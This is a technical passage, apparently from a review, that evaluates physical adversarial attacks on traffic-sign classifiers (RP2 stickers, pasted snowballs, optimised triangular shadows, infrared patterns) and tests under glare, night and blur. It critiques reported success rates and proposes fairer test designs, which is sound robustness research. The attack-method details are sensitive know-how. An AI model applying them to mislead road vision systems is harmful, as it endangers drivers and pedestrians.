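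The size penalty weakened the right-turn poster attack. Eykholt and colleagues restricted the mask to the arrow and raised the penalty's weight, *λ*, to keep the change subtle. LISA-CNN classified 11 of the 15 photographs as "stop", but with only 13% to 52% confidence. It classified three of the other four as "added lane", another yellow warning sign. The researchers suspect that warning signs look so alike that a small change is enough to make the classifier confuse them.

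The smallest sample that gives the drive-by test's 84.8% success rate is 33 frames, with 28 successes. At that rate, a majority vote over the whole approach would have returned "speed limit 45", even though the attack failed on some frames. It is disputed whether a real car would vote in that way, and whether such attacks matter to a moving car at all.

### The graffiti stickers, position by position

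The graffiti stickers had the lowest success rate, 66.67%, and Eykholt and colleagues published the classifier's top two labels for every photograph. Sorted by distance, the 15 results are:

| Distance | Photographs | "Speed limit 45" (target) | "Yield" | "Stop" (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 feet | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 to 40 feet | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 15 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

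The targeted success rate is 10 of 15 (67%) and the untargeted rate is 11 of 15 (73%). All five targeted failures came at 5 or 10 feet. On a straight approach, the classifier would have labelled the sign "speed limit 45" at every position from 40 feet to 10 feet, and "stop" only at 5 feet. A car travelling at 20 mph covers those last 5 feet in less than a fifth of a second.

The overall rate of 67% therefore depends heavily on where the researchers stood. More than half of their positions are at 5 or 10 feet. Giving each of the seven distances equal weight raises the success rate to 84%, and leaving out the two shortest distances raises it to 100%. The rate is also uncertain because there are so few photographs, all of one sign. The 95% Wilson interval for 10 successes in 15 runs is 42% to 85%. Testers should publish the result for every position, as Eykholt and colleagues did, so that readers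 can reweight the results for the distances at which a car has to act.

The 15 positions do not separate distance from angle, which makes it hard to tell whether the stickers fail at close range. Every view at 30° or more is also at 5 or 10 feet, and only one of those four views was classified as the target. Comparing only the head-on views rules out angle as an explanation. At 10 feet, LISA-CNN assigned 48% to "speed limit 45" and 23% to "stop", while at 5 feet it assigned 27% and 40%. Resolution can't explain much of this reversal either, because resizing reduces both photographs to the same 32×32 pixels.

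Eykholt and colleagues suggest that the graffiti may have been less effective because of "region mismatches", where the stickers did not line up exactly with the areas the search had chosen. That may explain why the graffiti did worse than the art stickers, but it does not by itself explain why one set of stickers, fixed to the sign, worked at 10 feet and failed at 5. Differences in cropping or light between the two photographs could explain that change.

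### Cropping and light

The hand-made crops matched the clean images used in the search, but a detector's boxes are less regular. When the researchers repeated the art sticker test with random crops that each contained most or all of the sign, the targeted success rate on LISA-CNN fell from 100% to 70%, and the untargeted rate fell to 90%.

LISA-CNN's design makes it sensitive to shifts in the crop. If a crop is off by a tenth of the sign's width, everything in the 32×32 input moves by about three pixels. The first two layers each move in two-pixel steps, so the third layer in effect samples the image every four pixels. A three-pixel shift falls between those samples and changes the values of the responses as well as their positions. The fully connected layer then applies different weights to each cell of a 2×2 grid. An attacker who does not control the crop therefore loses some precision.

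Random cropping may also cause errors on its own. On GTSRB-CNN, the targeted success rate fell from 80% to 60% with random crops, while the untargeted rate rose from 87% to 100%. The looser crops may have pushed some borderline photographs out of "stop" and into arbitrary classes. To check this, a tester has to apply the same random crops to the clean photographs and drop every pair in which the classifier gets the clean crop wrong. Eykholt and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the random crops, so the 90% and 100% may include errors that the stickers did not cause.

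The lighting was also uncontrolled and varied from indoor to outdoor. If the close photographs were brighter or more evenly lit than the distant ones, part of the apparent effect of distance is due to lighting. A better design would photograph the clean and altered signs one after the other at each position, then repeat the whole set at another time of day. A tester can run the crop test on the same photographs by classifying each pair with many slightly shifted crop boxes, ideally with shifts as large as a real detector's errors.

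### Later tests with printed patterns

Researchers still use RP2 to test new networks. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) used it to compute patterns against LISA-CNN, then used the altered images in a transfer attack on four larger networks trained on 16 LISA classes. The four networks' accuracy fell from 98.6–99.3% on clean images to 43.6–56.8% on the altered ones. ViT-B/16, a transformer, scored lowest, which shows that replacing LISA-CNN's small convolutional design with a much larger modern one does not remove the weakness.

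MohajerAnsari and colleagues also attached two printed horizontal bars, covering about 19% of the surface, to a real "speed limit 35" sign and photographed it at 76, 203, 292 and 458 cm. With ordinary training, the four networks gave the correct label in 6 of 16 cases. All four distances are at or below 15 feet, which includes the range where the graffiti stickers were least effective. The two results do not conflict, because the sign, the pattern and the networks were all different. The published count covers only the sign with the bars, so without matching photographs of the bare sign, we cannot tell how many of the ten errors the bars caused.

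Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, tested Chinese signs instead of LISA signs. They altered only a thin ring along the sign's edge, leaving the symbol untouched. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, both head-on and at 15° to either side. All four of their networks classified every clean print correctly. The altered prints fooled the network used to search for the alteration 78.3% of the time and the other three between 43.3% and 51.7%.

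Two details of this test make the attack look stronger than it may be on a road. First, Ji and colleagues printed the patterns that had transferred best in digital tests, so the rates apply only to those patterns. Second, a sign on A4 paper is at most 21 cm wide. At 1.5 metres it fills as much of the image as a full-size stop sign at about 18 feet, so no sign in the test looked as small as a full-size one would at 40 or 250 feet.

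### Stickers and snowballs pasted in by computer

Physical tests were once the norm for LISA. The 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists 19 attacks on traffic sign models and marks 15 as tested in the real world, including all five that used LISA. By contrast, three LISA studies from 2025 altered only stored images.

In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer looked for a place where the same plain rectangle would fool LISA-CNN on any sign. They took three Google Street View images, of a stop, a yield and a merge sign, and found the area common to all three shapes. A program then tried one or two black or white rectangles, with sides from 5% to 50% of the sign's size, in every position. It kept the position where the classifier's average confidence in a wrong label was highest. The search needed only the classifier's outputs.

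Six combinations of sticker colour and number on the three images gave 18 cases, and LISA-CNN mislabelled the sign in 16. The most effective single sticker was black and measured 40% by 50% of the sign. It made LISA-CNN label all three signs "pedestrian crossing", with confidences of 65% to 88%.

Three images are weak evidence that a sticker position is "universal", especially as the researchers chose the positions on the same images they used to score them. They would need to choose the position on one set of signs and test it on another. A sticker can also score points without causing the classifier to mislabel all three signs. The published averages match the individual results only if a sign that keeps its correct label counts as zero. The best single white sticker averages 42.76%, which is the sum of 37.79% for the stop sign, 90.49% for the merge sign and zero for the correctly labeled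 yield sign, divided by three. Many other averages for white stickers are close to 32%, about what the merge sign alone would produce at 95% confidence, so most of those stickers may have caused the classifier to mislabel only one sign in three.

In 15 of the 16 errors, the network labelled the sign "pedestrian crossing", LISA's second most common label. Etim and Szefer don't explain why, since they treated the network as a black box. Still, the errors show that large, plain obstructions can make the network give different signs the same wrong label. A consistent wrong label is therefore poor evidence that an attack pattern was carefully computed, unless the attacker specified the label beforehand, as with RP2.

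The same two researchers used a similar method in *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*. They generated nine pictures of snowballs with three commercial image generators and pasted them one at a time onto five Street View signs, searching for the position and rotation that gave the most confident wrong label. LISA-CNN mislabelled the sign in 43 of 45 cases. It labelled the merge sign "pedestrian crossing" every time, with about 97% confidence. It labelled the stop sign "speed limit 25" five times, "yield" twice, and "speed limit 45" and "signal ahead" once each. A results table in the study labels these confidences "accuracy", which readers could mistake for the share of signs classified correctly.

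All four failures across the two studies involved a white object on the yield sign, with white stickers in two cases and snowballs in the other two. A plausible reason is that the centre of a yield sign is already white, so a white patch there changes little. The classifier's confidence on the clean stop sign (85.42%) and the clean merge sign (76.51%) is identical in both studies, so they almost certainly used the same images and the same trained network, and together amount to one experiment on a handful of signs.

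Neither study estimates how often ordinary stickers or snow would cause an error. For the stop sign, the program searched for about an hour and a half per snowball to find the worst position, which real snow would hit only by chance. The search must have classified many other positions along the way. The share of those that produced a wrong label would be a first estimate of the risk from a snowball thrown at random, and a tester repeating the study could record it without running extra tests. The simulation also leaves out everything RP2's last term was meant to handle, because each sign appears in one photograph, from one distance and angle, and the pasted object does not change with the viewpoint.

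### Changes to every pixel

Tadessa and colleagues' tests were the least like real road conditions. Their one-step and ten-step gradient attacks on the 47-class network compute a new change for each stored image and can alter every pixel, including the background, by up to *ε*.

| Limit *ε* | Accuracy after one gradient step | Accuracy after ten smaller steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 84.93% | 84.93% |
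| 0.05 | no test | 12.40% |
| 0.10 | 17.26% | 5.19% |
| 0.20 | 11.26% | 4.21% |
| 0.30 | 9.48% | 4.21% |
| 0.60 | 7.29% | no test |

Ten small steps within a limit of 0.10 did more damage than a single step of 0.60, because the attack recalculates the best direction after each step. A tester who tries only the single-step attack will overestimate a network's robustness.

The two results of 4.21% are identical because of the attack's step settings, not because the network's accuracy has reached a floor. Each of the ten steps moves a pixel by 0.02, so no pixel can move by more than 0.20 in total. Raising the limit to 0.30 changes nothing unless the attack also takes more or larger steps. Before concluding that a network has stopped getting worse, a tester should check that the number of steps multiplied by their size exceeds the limit.

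The meaning of *ε* also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Tadessa and colleagues normalise their images with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which stretches the usual range of 0 to 1 into −1 to 1. A limit of 0.10 is 5% of the full range from black to white if they applied it after this step and 10% if they applied it before, so comparing their results with other studies requires knowing which they did.

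These figures measure the network's sensitivity to tiny coordinated changes and give little evidence of how it would classify a real sign on a post. Nobody can print a new pattern for each frame. With the focal length assumed above, a 76 cm stop sign fills the network's 128-pixel input only within about 19 feet, and from farther away the camera could not record the pattern's finest details.

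## Testing natural glare, darkness, weather and blur

Sunlight, headlights and fog can also change every pixel of a sign, but these changes are not chosen to do the most harm. The settings of the camera that captures the sign also partly determine how much of it remains visible in the image the classifier receives.

### How light becomes pixel values

A simple model of one pixel is

*v* = min(1, *k* · (*L* + *G*) + noise)

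Here *L* is the light from one point on the sign, *G* is stray light that glare spreads over the picture, *k* is the exposure, and 1 is the highest value the sensor can record. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the three settings that determine *k*. A slower shutter lets in more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture also lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. A higher ISO, the sensor's sensitivity setting, brightens the picture but adds noise. Most cameras choose these settings automatically for human viewers, so the pictures may not suit a model.

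Too much exposure causes saturation. Suppose the white letters of a stop sign give *L* = 0.8 and the red background gives 0.2, with *k* = 1 and no glare. If the exposure rises eightfold, the values would be 6.4 and 1.6, but the sensor records 1 for both. The letters disappear, and darkening the image afterwards can't restore them.

Stray light does less damage if the sensor does not saturate. If a sign's letters have a brightness of 0.8 and its background 0.2, the contrast between them is (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. Adding stray light of 1.0 to both reduces the contrast to 0.2. If the camera then halves its exposure, it records 0.9 and 0.6, and software can stretch that difference until the letters stand out again, though this also amplifies the noise.

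A low sun in the frame can also make the camera cut its exposure so far that the sign comes out nearly black. The count from a pixel that collects *N* photons varies randomly by about √*N*, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Brightening the picture later amplifies the noise along with the signal. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *YOLO-LLTS*, a study of Chinese signs at night, warn that simply brightening dark images loses original information and adds noise.

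Dim light also tends to lengthen the exposure. If a car is travelling at 20 mph and a stop sign is 40 feet ahead and 3 metres to one side, the sign's image moves at about 180 pixels per second, given the 1,000-pixel focal length assumed earlier. An exposure of 1/60 second smears the image by 3 pixels, and one of 1/15 second smears it by 12 pixels, a fifth of the sign's width.

Most road signs are retroreflective, meaning they reflect headlight beams back towards the car. At night a sign may be the brightest thing in the frame, and an exposure that suits the road can saturate the sign. Ignoring the shape of the beam, headlights illuminate a sign 25 times more strongly at 50 feet than at 250 feet, so the sign can go from too dark to too bright as the car approaches. Esfahani (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, notes that lamps and reflective surfaces cause glare at night, and that the glare's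 appearance depends on shutter speed and exposure.

Brightness augmentation, the usual preparation for such changes, randomly scales or shifts the pixel values of training images. It can imitate only some of them:

| Effect | Can brightness augmentation imitate it? | What the image loses |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate change of exposure | Yes | Very little |
| Even veil of stray light | Yes, if it also lowers contrast | Faint detail, to noise |
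| Colour shift from a low sun or street lamps | Only by scaling red, green and blue separately | Little, unless one colour saturates |
| Saturation | Roughly, by scaling values up and cutting them off at white | Everything inside the saturated area |
| Very low light | No, because it adds no sensor noise | Fine detail, to noise |
| Motion blur | No | Fine detail |
| Retroreflection | No, because it brightens the sign far more than its surroundings | Lettering, if the sign saturates |

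Training on artificially saturated images can teach a network to rely on features that are still visible, such as the octagonal outline of a stop sign, but it can't help the network distinguish "speed limit 25" from "speed limit 35" when saturation has erased the digits.

### GLARE, an extension of LISA

LISA contains no strong sun glare. Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) built *GLARE*, a dataset of 2,157 American images in LISA's annotation format, to fill that gap. They collected 463 dashcam videos around Orlando, Florida, and found glare in 163. After further screening, they kept 189 short tracks from 33 videos, about 18 minutes in total. They labelled every fifth frame, up to 30 per sign. The images cover 41 sign types and four kinds of glare: a clear sun, a sun among bright clouds, bright clouds hiding the sun, and glare caused by camera settings or other interference. The images are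 not labelled by kind of glare, so a tester cannot score each kind separately.

Gray and colleagues trained seven detectors on LISA alone, on GLARE alone and on both, then tested them on GLARE images. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the labelled box by a required amount. The first three score columns average mAP over requirements from 50% to 95%, and the last three require only 50%.

| Detector | LISA | GLARE | Both | LISA, 50% | GLARE, 50% | Both, 50% |
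|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.7 | 35.8 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 55.1 | 68.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 14.9 | 37.5 | 42.4 | 26.9 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| Deformable DETR | 24.1 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 42.1 | 62.0 | 71.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 20.6 | 45.2 | 48.7 | 39.3 | 68.7 | 73.9 |
| YOLOX | 10.0 | 34.6 | 41.1 | 17.0 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| TOOD | 31.2 | 42.6 | 49.8 | 57.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 15.0 | 41.0 | 43.9 | 24.8 | 58.7 | 64.6 |
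| Average | 19.4 | 39.6 | 45.3 | 34.7 | 59.2 | 67.9 |

The study reports an average score of 42.3 for detectors trained on both GLARE and LISA, but the seven individual scores average 45.3. Adding LISA to GLARE therefore raised the average by 5.6 points, not the published 2.7.

Gray and colleagues conclude that glare noticeably impairs detection. The gap between 19.4 and 39.6 is consistent with that, but it doesn't measure the effect of glare, because more than glare changed between the training runs. Training on GLARE also exposed the detectors to the Orlando cameras, roads and resolution. Gray and colleagues also added three copies of each GLARE training image, altered with noise, blur and colour changes, but they mention no such copies for LISA-only training.

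The test sets also differed. Gray and colleagues tested the LISA-trained detectors only on the sign types that both datasets contain. This excluded signs the detectors had not been trained on, but it makes the averages hard to compare. Most of the test set appears to come from five videos held out of training. But about half the sign types occur in only one video, so the researchers added the last frames of some rare types from other videos. Those frames may closely resemble training frames, which would help only the detectors trained on GLARE.

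The researchers could have built a better control from the 300 videos without usable glare that they set aside, many of which presumably showed signs in ordinary light. A detector trained on those videos would have footage from the same cameras and roads, but without the glare. Comparing it with a GLARE-trained detector on the same test images would come much closer to isolating the effect of glare.

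The choice of detector also matters. TOOD scored 31.2 after training on LISA alone, three times YOLOX's score. TOOD started from weights trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, while the YOLO models started from random weights. That difference probably doesn't explain TOOD's lead, because YOLOv8 trained on LISA scored 12.6 when it started from COCO weights, down from 15.0 with random weights.

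### What GLARE's labels leave out

In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) found that the glare in GLARE's images was mostly in the sky and not on the signs. Such glare can still spread stray light over the picture or make the camera underexpose the sign. But GLARE mainly tests signs seen near a bright sky, so high scores on it would be weak evidence that a classifier can handle signs whose lettering has saturated.

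They also found that GLARE labels only one sign per image, although many images show several. If a detector correctly finds three signs and only one has a label, the other two count as false detections. The choice of which sign to label changes between neighbouring frames, and the box around a labelled sign varies even while the car stands still.

These faults lower every detector's score, and they may also widen the gap between detectors trained on LISA and those trained on GLARE. LISA's annotators labelled every sign in a chosen frame, so a detector trained on LISA learns to report them all, which GLARE's scoring penalises. A detector trained on GLARE may learn to report fewer signs.

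Classifier tests avoid most of this problem, because a tester can crop the labelled sign and ignore the rest of the image. Gray and colleagues tested only detectors, but LISA's scripts work on GLARE's files, so running LISA-CNN on the sign types that LISA and GLARE share would take little work.

### Controlled corruption: CURE-TSR and CURE-TSD

Software can change one condition at a time on otherwise identical images. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) did this with crops of 14 sign types from Belgian road videos and a driving simulator. They simulated 12 conditions at five levels each, trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 unaltered real crops, and tested them on the same 3,334 real crops under every condition and level. The classifier most similar to LISA-CNN was a small network with two convolutional layers.

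Darkening lowered the classifiers' accuracy by a few per cent at most, while severe overexposure and both kinds of blur lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 27%. Video compression errors lowered accuracy the most, by at least 30% even at the mildest level, because they displaced parts of the sign. Much of the accuracy loss from simulated rain occurred at the mildest level, because even light rain covered parts of the sign.

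The darkening result owes a lot to preprocessing. Temel and colleagues divided each image by its overall magnitude, so a uniform change of brightness cancels out:

*kx* / ‖*kx*‖ = *x* / ‖*x*‖

for any positive *k*, apart from rounding. The cancellation fails once bright pixels hit the upper limit, which is why overexposure still caused errors. A LISA network may have no such protection. The fixed normalisation that Tadessa and colleagues used, for example, leaves differences in brightness in place.

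The simulated darkness is also easier for a classifier to handle than real darkness. The filter divides a well-exposed picture by a constant, which reduces signal and noise by the same factor, whereas a camera at night collects fewer photons and records a noisier image. The CURE-TSR result is therefore only weak evidence about night driving, although it is good evidence about uniform dimming.

Adding 3,080 corrupted images to the training set lowered average accuracy by 0.45%. These were copies of crops already in the set, so they introduced no new signs. Corrupted simulator images, which added new angles and lighting, improved results for 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and condition. The average gain was 2.12% under darkening but 0.75% under overexposure, where missing detail limits how much any training can help.

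*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) applied the same 12 conditions to 49 Belgian videos of 300 frames each and tested the two best detectors from a 2017 competition on them. The table gives recall, the share of signs each detector found.

| Condition | First detector | Second detector | Fall in their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.07 | |
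| Overexposure | 0.01 | 0.02 | 92% |
| Darkening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 41% |
| Rain | 0.00 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Haze | 0.00 | 0.07 | 79% |
| Snow | 0.04 | 0.06 | 72% |
| Dirty lens | 0.04 | 0.07 | 71% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.03 | 0.08 | 70% |
| Lens blur | 0.12 | 0.08 | 45% |
| Sensor noise | 0.10 | 0.04 | 62% |
| Colour removed | 0.00 | 0.07 | 82% |
| Striped shadow | 0.23 | 0.06 | 21% |
| Compression errors | 0.02 | 0.01 | 93% |

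Averaged over all conditions, recall fell by 80% for the first detector and 22% for the second. The smaller drop does not make the second detector the better choice, because it found only 7% of the signs in unaltered video and its recall had little room to fall. Robustness scores given as percentage losses should therefore appear alongside the score on unaltered video.

When colour was removed, the first detector found almost no signs but the second was barely affected, so the two relied on very different features. A network trained on LISA, which has many greyscale images, may behave more like the second detector without colour.

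Overexposure did far more harm than darkening in both datasets, but the size of the difference depends on the filter settings. The five overexposure levels were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 stops, and each stop doubles the light. The second level therefore brightens the picture eightfold, and the fifth brightens it 512-fold, far beyond the error of a working automatic exposure. Temel and colleagues set the levels by eye, so level 3 rain and level 3 haze are not physically equivalent, and the ranking of conditions could change with other settings. For shadow, they used a regular pattern of stripes because realistic shadows are hard to simulate.

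### Small crops as a test of clarity

Distant signs appear in less detail, even in perfect light. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with TS-1M, a worldwide collection of over a million sign images. Their "low-clarity" set contains the test crops smaller than 30×30 pixels. With the focal length assumed earlier, a 76 cm stop sign is that small beyond about 83 feet.

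| Model | All test images | Crops under 30×30 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 87.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 92.4% | 86.2% |
| MAE | 91.6% | 83.3% |

ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, made about 1.7 times as many errors on the small crops as on the full test set. CLIP, which was first trained to match images with text, made about 1.5 times as many. Zhao and colleagues credit CLIP's advantage to its knowledge of language, which they think compensates for missing visual detail. The comparison can't confirm that explanation, because CLIP was also first trained on different images from the other models.

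The "low-clarity" test set selects crops by size alone, so it includes sharp, well-lit small crops and excludes large ones ruined by glare or motion. The small crops may also contain a different mix of sign types and countries, which could itself raise or lower accuracy. Because the full test set includes the small crops, the difference in accuracy between small and large crops must be greater than the table shows.

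Near-identical images in the training and test sets may have raised all these scores. Zhao and colleagues kept each original image and its altered copies on the same side of the split, but they do not report doing the same for different video frames of one sign, which LISA and several of their other sources contain.

### Signs at night

For *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) collected 10,004 night images in six Indian districts, 6,004 of them showing signs, using smartphones and an action camera that cost about $60. For eight sign types that also appear in an existing Indian daytime dataset, they trained three models on day images, on an equal mix of day and night images, and on night images, and tested every version at night. Detection scores are mAP with a 50% overlap requirement,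 and classification scores are accuracy on signs cropped using hand-drawn boxes.

| Task and model | Day training | Mixed training | Night training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, YOLO-TS | 5.3 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| Detection, LENS-Net | 5.9 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Classification, YOLO-TS | 71.8% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| Classification, LENS-Net | 83.7% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Classification, earlier Indian model | 71.6% | 92.5% | 96.4% |

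Models trained on daytime images could still classify most signs when someone had drawn boxes around them, but they could hardly find the signs themselves. Testing only on cropped images would have hidden most of this failure.

Mishra and Lone attribute the recovery to the night images, and their mixed training set makes the amount of training data an unlikely explanation. But the day images came from another dataset, so the night images also introduced the models to the cameras, roads and labelling style of the test, which could have contributed to the recovery. A drop to about 5 is so extreme that darkness may not be the only cause. Running the day-trained models on the new dataset's 1,012 daytime images from the same routes would help test this. If detection stayed near 5, darkness could not be the main cause.

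Two choices probably inflate the night scores. The researchers discarded frames in which glare or blur had made every sign unrecognisable, and they split the images by class balance, so images of the same physical sign could fall in both the training and test sets. Lin and colleagues split their own dataset of 4,062 Chinese night images more strictly, training on thirteen cities and testing on four others. In Mishra and Lone's tests, YOLO-TS scored 90.8 on all 41 classes of the Indian dataset but only 76.5 on the Chinese one, even though the Chinese dataset has only three broad classes. Testing on different cities may be one reason for the lower score, but the datasets also differ in cameras and sign sizes.

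Neither dataset has labels for retroreflection, so these results can't show whether a network trained on daytime images fails at night because signs are too dark, too bright or too blurred.

### Building a fair lighting test

To isolate the effect of light, a tester has to photograph the same signs with the same camera from the same place and change only the light. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test close to this. It runs a detector on a scene under even lighting, stores the detector's boxes as the reference, and measures how well the detector's boxes under glare overlap them. But this reference contains the detector's own mistakes. Any sign it missed under even lighting is left out of the test, so human labels would be safer.

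Baek, Park and colleagues controlled the camera as well. In a dark room with two lamps, they displayed 2,000 photographs of everyday objects on a screen and took 202,000 pictures of them with different lighting and camera settings. Room lighting affects a screen less than a sign because the screen emits its own light. In the follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), Baek, Han and colleagues used six lighting conditions and objects that do not emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these were printed images, which are closer to a road sign but lack its retroreflective surface.

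The follow-up used 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures per scene. The manual settings combined shutter speeds from 1/4 to 1/1000 second with wide ranges of ISO and aperture, so the brightest exposure was about 160,000 times the darkest. An average over all 27 mostly reflects exposures that no car camera would use. Results under automatic exposure are a better guide to how a classifier would perform on the road.

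A version for road signs could work like this:

1. Mount the camera on a tripod and use real signs with retroreflective sheeting, including several physical examples of each type.
2. Photograph each sign in even daylight as the reference, then under a low sun, at dusk, and at night with headlights on and off. Keep the distance and angle fixed.
3. Take each picture twice, once with automatic exposure and once with the reference settings. The first shows what a car would record, and the second shows the effect of the light alone.
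4. For sun glare, take another picture with a small board that shades the lens but not the sign. The difference between the pictures shows how much harm comes from sunlight entering the lens.
5. Cut out the sign with the same box in every picture, so that a shifted crop can't cause an error.
6. Record the shutter speed, ISO, aperture, share of saturated pixels and contrast between lettering and background.
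7. Repeat the series at several distances, and test motion blur separately from a moving car.

The tester should then compare the classifier's results on the same sign in different conditions. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 different signs correctly in even light and 80 under glare, with 12 signs correct only in even light and 2 only under glare. If glare were harmless, each of those 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The same scores from two separate sets of 100 signs would give much weaker evidence, because one set might be harder to classify than the other.

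## Testing shadows and light patterns chosen to cause errors

Testing a classifier under fixed lighting conditions, such as dusk or a low sun, measures its average performance in those conditions. But an attacker who controls where a shadow falls needs only one shadow that causes an error. A classifier can therefore do well on ordinary shadows and still fail on almost every sign when someone searches for the worst shadow for each.

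### How a search turns rare errors into likely ones

Suppose 1% of all possible shadows on a stop sign make a classifier give the wrong label. A tester who casts one random shadow on each of many such signs will measure 99% accuracy. An attacker who keeps trying random shadows on one sign, and stops at the first error, succeeds within *n* tries with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 60% for 91 tries and 99% for 500. A search that learns from its earlier tries usually needs fewer.

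In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) tested a network trained on GTSRB. They simulated patterns of infrared light, which people can't see but some cameras record, on 25 images from each of the 43 classes. Patterns placed by a search caused errors in 90.6% of cases on average, about twice the rate for patterns placed at random.

### How a shadow creates a false edge

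The best-known lighting attack on LISA-CNN comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*. They simulate a shadow by darkening a polygon, normally a triangle, on the face of the sign. First they convert the image to CIELAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness (*L*) and two for colour (*A* and *B*). For every pixel inside both the triangle and the sign, they then set

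*L*′ = *k* · *L*

and leave *A* and *B* unchanged. A smaller *k* gives a darker shadow. Their standard value, 0.43, is the average they measured in 400 photographs of real shadows. In those photographs, *A* and *B* in the shade averaged 99% and 90% of their values in the light, so leaving them alone is a reasonable simplification.

Here are invented lightness values, from 0 to 100, for a row of eight pixels across a white sign with two black strokes. The shadow covers pixels 5 to 8.

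| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| After | 90 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 38.7 | 8.6 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

The shadow makes pixels 4 and 5, which were equally light, differ by 51.3. It also reduces the difference between the real stroke at pixel 6 and its neighbours from 70 to 30.1. A filter that responds to differences in lightness will therefore respond more strongly to the shadow's edge than to the stroke beside it. If that edge runs diagonally across a digit, the classifier may treat it as part of the digit.

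The lettering is still there, since white remains 4.5 times as light as black on both sides of the edge. Dividing the whole image by its overall magnitude protected the classifiers in CURE-TSR from uniform dimming, but it doesn't remove the false edge, because it scales both sides by the same amount.

The simulated shadow hides lettering slightly more than a real one would. CIELAB lightness follows human perception, so multiplying it by 0.43 removes about 86% of the light from the white pixels but only 68% from the black ones. A real shadow would remove roughly the same share from both, leaving a lightness difference of about 35 at the stroke instead of 30.1.

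A sharp-edged shadow is realistic only if the object casting it is close to the sign. The sun is about half a degree wide, so the edge of a shadow cast from 1 metre away is blurred over about 9 mm. When a 76 cm sign is shrunk to 32 pixels across, each pixel covers 24 mm and that blur disappears. A branch 10 metres away casts a shadow whose edge is blurred over about 9 cm, or four pixels. A test of ordinary shadows should include soft edges like this.

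### Searching with only the model's outputs

Six numbers, the coordinates of its three corners, define a triangle. Zhong and colleagues search for them with particle swarm optimisation, a method that moves many candidate solutions at once:

1. Place a population of random triangles on the image.
2. Darken the image with each triangle and record the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
3. Move each triangle towards the best position it has had so far and the best position any triangle has had.
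4. Repeat until the classifier gives a wrong label or the search reaches its limit. After a failure, start again with new random triangles, up to five runs in all.

This is a black-box attack. Zhong and colleagues first tried to estimate gradients from the classifier's confidences, but the estimates were unreliable. They suspect this is because corners sit on whole pixels and each pixel is either inside or outside the triangle.

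The search also needs a mask that marks the face of the sign. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* applies the attack to Street View photographs and creates a new mask for each one, because the viewing angle changes the sign's outline.

### Checking the 98.23% success rate

Zhong and colleagues report that the attack caused errors on 98.23% of test images from LISA and 90.47% from GTSRB. They repeated the attack at twelve shadow strengths, four of which appear here. A query is one image submitted to the classifier, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

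| *k* | LISA-CNN success | LISA-CNN queries | GTSRB-CNN success | GTSRB-CNN queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (dark) | 100% | 26.6 | 97.37% | 98.3 |
| 0.43 (standard) | 98.23% | 91.2 | 90.47% | 126.8 |
| 0.55 | 93.18% | 169.2 | 84.25% | 188.3 |
| 0.70 (faint) | 72.71% | 293.4 | 66.73% | 343.4 |

All twelve LISA percentages match whole numbers of images out of 733, so 98.23% means 720 errors in 733 images. The full test set was probably much larger. A 20% split of the 6,834 images in the 16-class version would contain 1,367, and the network's clean accuracy of 99.63% matches five errors in 1,367. Zhong and colleagues removed images in which the sign's average lightness was below 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, because those signs were already dark or in shadow. If the full test set had 1,367 images, this rule removed about 46% of them, and the result applies only to the brighter images that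 remained.

They also divide by all the remaining images, including any that the classifier got wrong without a shadow. The classifier makes about five such errors in the whole test set, so this can add at most 0.7 percentage points to the LISA figure.

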